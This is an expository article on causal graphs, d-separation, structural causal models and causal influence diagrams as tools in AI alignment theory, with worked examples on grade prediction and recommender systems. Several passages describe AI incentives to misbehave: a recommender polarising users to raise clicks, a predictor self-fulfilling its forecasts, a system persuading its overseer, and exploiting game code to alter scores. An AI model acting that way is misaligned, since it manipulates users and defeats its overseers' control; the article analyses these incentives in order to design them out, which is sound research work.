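# Causal graphs, influence diagrams and finite factored sets in AI alignment theory

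## Causal graphs, d-separation and structural causal models

Causal graphs, causal influence diagrams and finite factored sets are mathematical models of which quantities depend on which others. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed much of its theory from the 1980s on, for use in statistics and artificial intelligence. An influence diagram adds an agent's decisions and goals to the graph. A finite factored set, which the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2021, represents the world as a product of independent factors instead of a graph. Researchers use all three in AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

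Alignment theorists use these models to work out what an AI system's choices depend on and what the system has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. In the first, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently by gender or race. In the second, a recommender system picks posts to get clicks, and its designers do not want it to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Both cases require a model of what causes what, because correlations alone cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. Predictions may correlate with race because the model uses race itself, or because it uses the applicant's school and race affects who attends which school. Similarly, posts will match the user's opinions whether the recommender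 follows those opinions or changes them.

### Independence and the graph

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as tomorrow's rainfall or a student's grade. Formally, it is a function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. The joint distribution of several variables gives a probability to every combination of their values, and it determines the conditional probabilities: P(x | y) = P(x, y) / P(y). Two variables X and Y are independent if P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for all x and y, which means that learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)P(y | z) for all x and y and every z with positive probability. This means that once Z is known, learning Y gives no further information about X.

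A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG: its nodes are variables, its arrows run from direct causes to effects, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows forward. Each node v comes with a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents, and the joint distribution is the product of the tables:

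P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵥ P(xᵥ | parents of v)

*Causality: A Brief Introduction* is a primer by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which applies causal models to AI safety. Its example graph has a single arrow, from a sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. If it is on, the grass is certain to be green, and if it is off, the grass is green with probability 0.3. The product formula gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for "on and green" and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for "off and green", so the grass is green with probability 0.51.

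The product formula doesn't reduce the number of parameters when there are only two variables, but it can with more. An unrestricted joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 numbers, whereas a graph in which no node has more than two parents needs at most 40. Fewer numbers are needed because the missing arrows impose independences. The Markov condition states that each variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents. Solus (2026), in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, proves that a distribution factorises along a graph exactly when it satisfies the Markov condition for that graph.

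### Chains, forks and colliders

The Markov condition lists only some of the independences that a graph implies. The rest can be derived from it, but the algebra is sometimes tedious. D-separation (the d is for "directed") lets us read them all off the graph. It depends on how the arrows meet at the middle node of three in a row, and there are three possible arrangements.

Solus gives an example from genetics. In the chain mother → child → grandchild, the mother's genes are informative about the grandchild's. Once the child's genes are known, the mother's add no further information, so conditioning on the middle node makes the two ends independent. A fork behaves the same way. Two half-siblings who share only their mother resemble each other genetically, but given the mother's genes, what one child inherited from her doesn't help predict what the other inherited.

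In the collider, mother → child ← father, conditioning on the middle variable creates dependence instead of removing it. The genes of two unrelated parents are independent, but they become dependent once we condition on the child's, because a trait that the child has and the mother lacks probably came from the father. Conditioning on the grandchild's genes has a similar but weaker effect, since they are evidence about the child's.

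Since colliders go against most people's intuition, it is worth doing one with numbers. Let A and B be independent bits with P(A=1) = 0.3 and P(B=1) = 0.2, and let C be 1 if either of them is 1. Then P(C=1) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Since A=1 guarantees C=1,

P(A=1 | C=1) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68.

If we also learn that B=1, the probability of A=1 drops back to 0.3, because B=1 guarantees C=1 and so C=1 is no longer evidence about A. If we instead learned that B=0, A would have to be 1. A and B are therefore strongly dependent given C=1, even though neither influences the other and they have no common cause. When C=0, both bits are 0 and they are trivially independent, but conditional independence has to hold at every value of C. A noisy report of C has the same effect. If D is a copy of C that is wrong one time in ten, P(A=1 | D=1) is about 0.60, and it also falls to 0.3 once we know that B=1.

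The general rule puts these cases together. A set of nodes Z blocks a path between two nodes, whichever way the arrows on the path point, if the path contains either

- a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 1989; online edition 2013) works through a graph in which two nodes share a common cause and a common effect, and the common effect has a further effect downstream. Two paths connect the two nodes. Conditioning on the common cause blocks the fork, and the collider blocks the other path as long as nobody conditions on it or its downstream effect, so the common cause alone d-separates the two nodes. Conditioning on the downstream effect as well opens the path through the collider, which in regression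 terms means that controlling for one more variable has created a dependence.

A theorem from 1988 justifies d-separation. For any causal graph, X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph if and only if Z d-separates X from Y. D-separation is therefore sound, meaning that every independence it implies holds in all of these distributions, and complete, meaning that it identifies every independence they all share. An individual distribution may have further independences because of its particular numbers, but nobody could find those from the arrows alone.

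Geiger and colleagues add an algorithm that finds every node d-separated from a given set in time proportional to the number of arrows. They also use d-separation to find which probability tables matter to a query. They give each node a dummy parent that represents its table, and check which dummies are d-separated from the queried variable. Mechanism variables, which alignment theorists later used to define agents, use the same device.

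### From a distribution back to a graph

Causal discovery infers graphs from data. It tests which independences hold and looks for graphs that would account for them. The Markov condition is not enough for this, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and so fits any distribution. Discovery therefore also needs the converse assumption, faithfulness: the distribution has no independences beyond those implied by d-separation in the true graph. Such a distribution is generic, meaning that its independences all come from the graph's structure rather than from numerical coincidence.

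Two variables can be independent by coincidence even when one causes the other. Let A and B be fair coin flips and let C be 1 when they differ. A is a cause of C, but C is 1 half the time whatever A is, so the two are independent. All three pairs are independent, and we can't tell from the distribution which variable is the effect of the other two. If B is 1 with probability 0.51, A and C are no longer independent, because C is 1 in 51 per cent of cases when A=0 and in 49 per cent when A=1.

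The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences have probability zero. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, first published in 1995) proves this for variables with finitely many values, provided the tables are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the entries of the tables satisfy a non-trivial polynomial equation, and the solutions of such an equation have zero volume.

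It is debatable how reassuring this theorem is. Meek points out that the trouble in practice comes from near violations. With a thousand observations, nobody could reliably tell the 51 and 49 per cent above from a true independence. Real probability tables also need not come from a smooth distribution. If one variable is an exact function of others, as C is of A and B, its table consists of zeros and ones, and such tables also form a set of zero volume. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance where deterministic relations are common.

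Even if we assume faithfulness and have unlimited data, more than one graph usually fits the independences. Graphs with the same d-separations are called Markov equivalent. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked to each other. The chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c are equivalent, because each implies only that a and c are independent given b. The collider a → b ← c is not equivalent to any other graph, because it implies that a and c are independent without conditioning on b.

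With only two variables, observation alone cannot show which way the arrow points. Both a → b and b → a have one link and no collider, and by Bayes' rule P(a)P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b)P(a | b). Suppose the arrow in the garden example is reversed, so that the grass is green with probability 0.51, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3/0.51 ≈ 0.59 when the grass is green and never when it is not. Every combination of sprinkler and grass then has the same probability as before.

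Independences can determine more of the arrow directions in larger graphs. Solus gives an example with six nodes and a single collider, 2 → 4 ← 3. The independences determine the collider's two arrows. They also determine 4 → 5 and 4 → 6, because reversing either arrow would create a new collider at node 4 and change the independences. The remaining links could point either way. Discovery algorithms therefore tend to return a partly directed graph that represents an equivalence class. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that users easily read too much into such graphs.

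Some methods get past this limit by assuming a particular form for the functions or the noise, Zheng and colleagues note, and using asymmetries that independence tests ignore. Another option is to test more independences. Mayer observes in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2025) that classical discovery considers only independences among the graph's own nodes. The factored-set approach replaces the graph with a product of independent factors and considers every variable that can be computed from them.

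### Seeing and doing

Markov equivalent graphs can't be told apart by observation, but they predict different results from interventions, and this difference gives the arrows their causal meaning. In Pearl's account, X causes Y if an intervention that sets X would change Y. In the original graph, turning the sprinkler on by hand makes the grass certain to be green. In the reversed graph, it leaves the probability of green grass at 0.51, because there the sprinkler only responds to the grass. Painting the grass green in the original graph leaves the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.3, although *seeing* green grass raises it to 0.59.

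Pearl writes do(X=x) for an intervention that sets X to x. In the product formula, the intervention deletes the table for X, fixes X at x wherever it appears in the other tables, and leaves those tables otherwise unchanged. Deleting the table removes the influence of X's usual causes, and keeping the others means assuming that the intervention directly changes only X. The joint distribution alone does not determine the result, because it can be factored into tables in more than one way and the graph determines which table to delete.

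The difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) is largest when X and Y share a cause. Pearl (2014), in slides for a keynote lecture, sets out the case of one common cause U with arrows into both X and Y, where deleting the table for X gives the adjustment formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u).

Ordinary conditioning uses P(u | x) in place of P(u). Suppose half the users of a website are interested in politics (U). The site shows a political post to 80 per cent of them and to 20 per cent of everyone else. Interested users click on a political post with probability 0.6 and on any other post with probability 0.5. For the remaining users, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. In the logs, political posts get clicks 52 per cent of the time and other posts 18 per cent, a gap of 34 points. Under intervention, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, a gap of 10 points. The other 24 points arise because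 interested users, who click more on both kinds of post, are shown more political ones. A randomised experiment would measure the 10-point effect directly, because choosing posts by coin flip removes the arrow from interest to post. Without an experiment, one has to know that U exists and measure it.

This is why, as Solus stresses, a distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for a graph is not yet a causal model. Reading the arrows causally requires further assumptions, including that the graph omits no common cause. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) make the same point about the whole field, defining causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study association.

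One such assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that somebody has already chosen the variables. A reader of the working group's primer objected to this in the comments, using the example of a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube is on the lawn. A person sees a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue as violet, but the sensor does not, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The reply was that the person and the sensor were measuring different variables. Once there is a definite way to read and set each variable, anyone who runs the experiment will get the same distribution of results. That seems right, but it concedes the objection, since the choice of variables stays outside the theory.

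### Structural causal models

Tables of probabilities are enough for predicting interventions. They do not suffice for questions about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether this patient would have recovered without the drug. For those Pearl uses a structural causal model, in which all the randomness sits in background variables and everything else is a matter of exact functions. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, each variable V in the graph has its own noise variable εᵥ and a function fᵥ, with

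V = fᵥ(parents of V, εᵥ),

and the noise variables are independent of one another. Choosing a distribution for the noise fixes the joint distribution of all the variables, and because the noise terms are independent, this distribution satisfies the Markov condition for the graph.

In an acyclic model, the equations have exactly one solution given the noise, which one can find by computing parents before children. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that with cycles, the equations may have several solutions or none, and an intervention can turn a well-behaved model into one with no solution. For example, with two bits, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, while X = Y and Y = 1 − X have none.

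In a structural causal model, do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. A soft intervention instead replaces the function for X with a different function of the same inputs. The potential response Yₓ is the value Y takes under do(X=x). For a fixed setting ε of all the noise, Y(ε) and Yₓ(ε) are the actual and hypothetical values of Y in the same case, so we can talk about what would have happened to a particular patient.

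Pearl's 2014 slides have a worked example with a student named Joe. Let X be the amount of some educational treatment, Z study time and Y a test score, with Z = 0.5X + ε₂ and Y = 0.7X + 0.4Z + ε₃. Joe has X = 0.5, Z = 1 and Y = 1.9. To calculate what he would have scored with twice the study time, we first use his data to find his noise term, ε₃ = 1.9 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 1.15. We then replace the equation for Z with Z = 2, which gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 1.15 = 2.3. The noise term stands for everything else about Joe that affects his score, and it keeps the same value in the hypothetical case.

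Answers to counterfactual questions depend on a model's functions, which experiments may not be able to determine. Let ε be a fair coin flip and consider two models of a treatment X and a recovery Y. In the first, Y = ε, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y is 1 when X and ε differ and 0 otherwise, so the treatment cures half the patients and harms the other half. Under both models, a trial would find that half the patients in each arm recover. But a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it under the first model and not under the second. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general limit that such retrospective questions cannot be answered from experimental data alone, just as questions about interventions cannot be answered from observational data alone. In *On Pearl's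 Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) study the resulting three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, as the Ladder of Causation.

The step from tables to functions matters more for counterfactuals than for drawing the diagram. In *On Structural Equations versus Causal Bayes Networks*, Pearl (2012) told a correspondent that the difference was too small to argue over. He was talking about drawing the diagram, which one can do by asking what factors determine a variable or what would change if one wiggled it. The two questions seldom give different results. His view is compatible with the working group's primer, which calls structural models strictly more powerful, because the extra power lies in counterfactuals. The main drawback the primer lists is that the deterministic functions are often hard to establish.

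Counterfactuals matter for the recommender system. Everitt and colleagues describe a model in which posts affect the user's opinion, and posts and opinion both affect clicks. To isolate the effect that runs through opinion, they nest one potential response inside another: the clicks the default post would get if the user's opinion were what it would have become after a different post. Because the post changes only in the inner response, it can affect clicks only through opinion. But the system chooses the posts, so no structural function determines them until it adopts a policy. This is why influence diagrams mark decisions and utilities as separate kinds of node.

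## Influence diagrams as causal graphs with decisions and goals

Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and their co-authors argue that adding decision and utility nodes to Pearl's graphs is enough to show, before anyone builds an agent, what incentives it will have. Incentives depend on the agent's objective and on how the environment responds to the agent, so the analysis requires no knowledge of the agent's internal workings, though it assumes the agent is competent enough to find whatever serves its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) see not needing to know the internal workings as an advantage for fairness work, because designers can ask whether a whole way of training tends to produce unfair models instead of examining trained models one by one.

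The graph has to be causal because the properties that matter for safety are causal. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that when we call a system controllable, we presumably mean that its overseer's instructions affect its actions. A correlation between instructions and actions is not enough for control, because a system could make the correlation perfect by persuading its overseer to order whatever it was going to do anyway.

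### Diagrams, policies and optimality

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson described them in 1984. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are divided into chance, decision and utility nodes. Utility nodes take real numbers as values and, in the later papers, have no children. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the parent's value when it decides. All other arrows represent causal influence in the usual sense.

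A structural causal influence model gives each chance and utility node a function and a noise variable, as in a structural causal model. The decision node D has a noise variable but no function. A policy π is a function that maps the values of D's parents and noise variable to a choice, and the noise allows the agent to randomise. Adding a policy produces an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and potential responses work as before. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected value of 𝒰, the sum of the utility nodes.

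Everitt and colleagues draw both of their examples as diagrams with a single decision. In grade prediction, the decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade ← gender
- predicted grade → accuracy

The model therefore sees each applicant's school and gender, but not race. In content recommendation, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks:

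- original opinion → model of opinion → posts
- original opinion → influenced opinion ← posts
- posts → clicks ← influenced opinion

### Value of information

The value of information of a variable X is the most the agent can achieve when it observes X before deciding, minus the most it can achieve when it doesn't:

VoI(X) = max E[𝒰] with the link X → D − max E[𝒰] without it

X must not be downstream of D, since the agent cannot observe the effects of a decision before making it.

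Suppose half the applicants attended school A and half school B, and that 80 per cent of A's pupils and 30 per cent of B's get a high grade. Accuracy is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A model given the applicant's school should predict a high grade for A and a low one for B, and it will be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75 per cent of the time. Without the school, the best it can do is predict a high grade for everyone, which is right 55 per cent of the time. The value of information of the school is therefore 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20.

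The graphical criterion can be checked without numbers. A diagram permits positive value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected to some utility node downstream of D, given D and D's other observations. Two nodes are d-connected when the conditioning set does not d-separate them. High school meets the criterion because it is d-connected to a utility node through education and grade, but gender does not, because in this diagram it affects only the prediction.

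An observation that meets the criterion is called requisite. Deleting the information links from all other observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. In the grade example, this removes only the arrow from gender to predicted grade.

The criterion also applies to variables that the agent cannot see. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) interprets positive value for such a variable as a reason for the agent to infer it from what it does see, or to find a way to observe it, as a poker player might sneak a look at an opponent's cards. Race has no such value if the model sees the school, because school d-separates race from grade. If the designers hide the school, race becomes worth inferring. For example, if 70 per cent of one racial group and 30 per cent of another group of equal size attended school A, 65 per cent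 of the first group and 45 per cent of the second would get high grades. A model that knew race but not school would then be right 60 per cent of the time, instead of 55 per cent if it knew neither.

### Response incentives

A response incentive exists on X if every optimal policy makes the decision D respond to X. Formally, for every optimal policy there is some intervention do(X=x) and some setting ε of the noise such that Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε). The policy stays fixed during the intervention. Requiring this of every optimal policy excludes responses that don't help the agent. For example, if two predictions are equally good for some applicant, an optimal policy could choose between them by gender, but another would ignore gender.

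A diagram permits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. In the grade example, race can therefore have a response incentive, because a path runs from race through the school to the prediction. With the numbers above, the best policy predicts a high grade for 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, although race is not an input and would not improve the predictions. If an applicant would have gone to a different school had their race been different, their prediction would also have been different.

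Response incentives are related to counterfactual fairness, a machine learning standard under which a decision about a person must not depend causally on a protected attribute. Carey and colleagues proved in 2020 that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair if and only if there is no response incentive on the attribute. In the grade example, designers can remove the incentive by removing the link from school to prediction, which lowers accuracy by 20 points with our numbers.

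Not everyone agrees that they should, because some critics of counterfactual fairness accept an effect of race that runs through a legitimate factor. The 2020 paper suggests a less strict test, which counts an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The incentive on race is not unfair by this test, because the model uses the school to predict grades and not as a proxy for race. A diagram can't be used to choose between the tests, because the choice depends on whether one objects to any effect of race on the prediction or only to a model that benefits from inferring race.

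### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

X has positive value of control if the agent could do better with the power to set X, meaning that some soft intervention g on X gives

max over π and g of E[𝒰_g] > max over π of E[𝒰].

A diagram allows control of a variable X to be valuable to the agent if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. For example, if the grade predictor could send every applicant to school A, its accuracy would rise from 75 to 80 per cent. Control can also be valuable because it improves the agent's information. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system uses a step counter to recommend a calorie intake. Better firmware for the counter would help the system, but forcing the counter to show a particular number would not.

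The grade predictor has no means of sending anyone anywhere, however. An instrumental control incentive picks out the variables that an agent both can influence and gains from influencing. It uses the nested potential response 𝒰_{X_d}, the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d and everything else followed the actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a set of observations o that occurs with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

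E[𝒰_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[𝒰 | o].

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the definition by splitting the decision into two copies. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. This incentive has the simplest criterion of the four, which is that X must lie on a directed path from D to a utility node.

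In the recommendation example, the user's influenced opinion lies on such a path. Suppose a user starts out moderate, and a run of polarising posts makes the user extreme while neutral posts change nothing. A moderate user clicks on 30 per cent of neutral posts and 20 per cent of polarising ones, but an extreme user clicks on 60 per cent of polarising ones. The best policy is therefore to polarise, which gives a click rate of 60 per cent. To test for the incentive, we keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. The click rate falls to 20 per cent, which is lower than the 30 per cent from neutral posts, so polarising is the best policy only because it changes the user's opinion.

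Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks, with the prediction based on the user's original opinion. The influenced opinion then has no path to the utility node, and in our example neutral posts score higher, at 0.3 to 0.2. The prediction must exclude the effect of changed opinions, and the 2020 paper suggests learning it from data in which each user saw only one post. There must also be no other variable that acts as a proxy for opinion, since an incentive to control the proxy could lead to the same choices.

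The redesigned system may still change people's opinions. If moderate users clicked on 35 per cent of polarising posts, the system would show those posts for their immediate appeal, and users would become extreme as a side effect. To cover such effects, Carey's thesis adds the concept of an impact incentive, which includes any influence an agent has on a variable, whether or not it serves the agent's objective.

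The table gives the incentives that the two diagrams permit.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Original opinion | yes | yes | yes | no |
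| Model of opinion | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinion | not defined | no | yes | yes |

### Why the definitions changed

The 2019 paper had only two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives, which are other names for positive value of information and positive value of control. The 2020 paper argued that these concepts overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour because they include things the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair.

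A safety proposal in the 2019 paper shows the practical difference. A question-answering system rewarded for correct answers could gain reward through self-fulfilling prophecies, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction then causes. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads it and the system earns a reward for being right. The system would still gain on tails if it could alter the world, so the intervention incentive remains, and the 2019 paper had to add separately that the system cannot act on it. There is no instrumental control incentive in either case, because no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward.

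The 2020 paper therefore introduced response incentives and control incentives. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts, but renamed the older pair value of information and value of control, the terms used in decision analysis, and renamed the control incentive the *instrumental* control incentive. This last concept is narrower than value of control, since any variable that can have an instrumental control incentive can also have value of control. Neither response incentives nor value of information includes the other, since race has a response incentive without value of information, and education has value of information without a response incentive.

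The newer definitions also require the models to contain functions. The 2019 version used probability tables, which are enough for comparing the best achievable utilities but not for the counterfactuals that response incentives involve.

### Why the criteria are sound and complete

A criterion is sound if no model on the diagram has the incentive when the criterion fails, and complete if some model has it whenever the criterion holds. Soundness for value of information follows from d-separation. If D and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D, then learning X doesn't change which of the available choices is best.

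For completeness, one has to construct a model in which X is valuable. The easy case has X as a fair coin flip and a utility of 1 if the decision matches it. An agent that sees X scores 1 and any other agent scores 0.5. The harder case is a path that is open only because the agent has observed a collider, such as

X ← R → C ← Q → U.

Let Q and R be independent fair coin flips, let X copy R, let C be 1 when Q and R differ and 0 otherwise, and give the agent a reward of 1 for guessing Q correctly. Neither C nor X alone provides information about Q, but together they determine it. For an agent that already sees C, observing X therefore raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The general proof extends this construction to any number of colliders like C.

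The criteria for response incentives and value of control use the minimal reduction, so their proofs must also show that an agent can do without all its nonrequisite observations at once. Showing this for each observation separately isn't enough. If two thermometers always give the same reading, each is useless to an agent that can read the other, but discarding both loses information. Everitt and colleagues use the intersection property of d-separation: if Y and Z together d-separate W from X, and X and Z together d-separate W from Y, then Z alone d-separates W from both. Probabilistic independence lacks this property when variables determine one another, as the thermometers do. But in the graph each thermometer has its own arrow from the temperature, so neither d-separates the other from the temperature, and the criterion counts both as requisite.

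After that step, the remaining soundness arguments are short. An agent that ignores its nonrequisite observations won't respond to variables that reach it only through them, and it gains nothing from controlling those variables unless they affect utility by another route. The proofs of the converse use models in which variables copy one another along the relevant path. For instrumental control incentives, for example, every node on the path from D through X to the utility node copies the one before it. The best decision is then 1, which gives utility 1, but utility would be 0 if X took the value it would have had under decision 0.

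### Several decisions

Most AI agents make more than one decision, so links have to be pruned one at a time. Suppose an analyst reads a report and writes a memo, and a manager with the same goals reads both before deciding. The memo adds nothing useful to what the manager learns from the report, so the link from the memo to the manager is removed. The analyst then has no effect on the outcome, so the link from the report to the analyst becomes nonrequisite too, although it was requisite before the first removal. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the order of removal does not affect the final graph and that every deleted observation has no value.

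Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the converse in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. They showed that if the link from a chance variable X survives the pruning, X has positive value of information in some model. The earlier construction no longer suffices, because a later decision may be able to match the coin flip without help from the earlier one. In their construction, the second decision has its own task of naming a position in a hidden string of bits and stating the bit there. It sees only one bit, and the first decision controls which one. A correct answer therefore reveals what the first decision was, and a second utility term can reward the first decision for matching X. The total utility can reach its maximum of 2 only if the first decision observes X.

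The theorem excludes links from earlier decisions, because an agent that can plan its first move in advance, without randomising, has no need to observe it later, even where the criterion classifies the link as requisite. The theorem also requires the diagram to be soluble, meaning the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. To test for solubility, one gives each decision a dummy parent that represents its rule, as Geiger, Verma and Pearl did for probability tables, and checks for d-separation. A diagram always passes if the agent remembers all its earlier observations and decisions. It fails if the agent leaves itself a note in code and then forgets the code, because the best way to read the note depends on how the agent wrote it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey,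 Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion for insoluble diagrams are necessary, but finding a complete criterion remains an open problem.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to a model of an AI system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. They show that the suggestions can be valuable to the system because they carry information about reward.

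There are two workarounds for the other three incentives, and Everitt and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both in their account for the working group. The first is to hold all decisions but one fixed, but real policies would often adapt to the hypothetical changes used in the definitions. The second is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, but this hides which decision has the incentive and fails when there are several agents. With several agents, having more information can even harm an agent, since an adversary who knows about it may act more cautiously.

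### What a diagram permits and who draws it

All four criteria test whether a diagram permits an incentive, but an agent may lack an incentive that its diagram permits. The 2019 paper acknowledges this, cites Meek's theorem that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all distributions, and suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives.

The suggestion fails for value of information. If the share of high grades at school B were 60 per cent instead of 30, grades would still depend on school, but the best prediction would be a high grade for everyone, so the value of information would be zero. It would stay at zero if we changed any of the numbers slightly. Such cases take up a substantial part of the space of models, whereas Meek's coincidences have zero volume. The suggestion also fails for response incentives, because the prediction in this example no longer responds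 to anything. It is more plausible for instrumental control incentives, which require only that two expected utilities differ, but the incentive may be tiny, and the criteria don't indicate its size.

The criteria are therefore more useful for ruling incentives out. If a diagram doesn't permit an incentive, no choice of functions or probabilities will produce it. A designer can therefore look for a diagram that doesn't permit the unwanted incentive, as in the redesigned recommender.

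That guarantee depends on the missing arrows, and the modeller decides which arrows are missing. The grade predictor has no incentive to respond to gender because the diagram has no arrow from gender to education or grade. If gender affects grades, perhaps because teachers mark boys and girls differently, gender becomes requisite and the guarantee no longer holds. The 2019 paper lists the need to know the diagram among its limitations. It argues that people often know the rough structure of a situation without knowing the numbers, and that the analysis is quick enough to repeat for several candidate diagrams.

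A cautious modeller can also include every doubtful arrow between variables other than the decision, because an extra arrow of this kind never removes a response or control incentive that the diagram already permitted. But the more arrows are added, the fewer incentives the diagram can rule out. This approach doesn't help with arrows that nobody thought of. For example, Everitt and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make the console run arbitrary code. A diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score.

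Data alone can't identify the right diagram either, because two diagrams can have the same distribution but different incentives. The modeller also has to know what the agent is optimising and assume that it optimises it perfectly. The 2019 paper defends perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. It also concedes that using the diagrams means assuming the agent reasons causally about its choices, which some agents may not do.

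Labelling nodes as decisions or utilities requires a further judgement. This is easy for a recommender whose designers wrote its objective, but harder for a system whose goals emerged in training. Some of the same researchers later proposed experiments on mechanism variables to settle which labels are correct.

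## Finding agents from experiments with mechanism variables

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find a system's decisions and goals by experiment instead of assuming them. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

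An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counted a system as an agent if treating it as pursuing an objective made its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock might count as an agent. The definition also fails for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because its behaviour is already too short to compress.

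Whether a machine counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that made it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and training it in a different environment would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but a policy that has stopped learning usually isn't. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is inconvenient, and argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

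### Mechanism variables

The definition compares worlds in which actions have different effects, so the model needs variables for those effects. Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, an extra parent whose value is the rule that relates V to its other parents. The mechanism of a chance variable is in effect its probability table, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Unlike the dummy parents of Geiger, Verma and Pearl, the mechanisms in a mechanised causal graph can have arrows between them, and these arrows may form cycles. Causal modellers usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Agents violate this assumption because their decision rules respond to the consequences of their actions.

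The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary arrows are D → X → U, and the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule D̃, the slipperiness of the ice X̃ and the placement of the cheese Ũ. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

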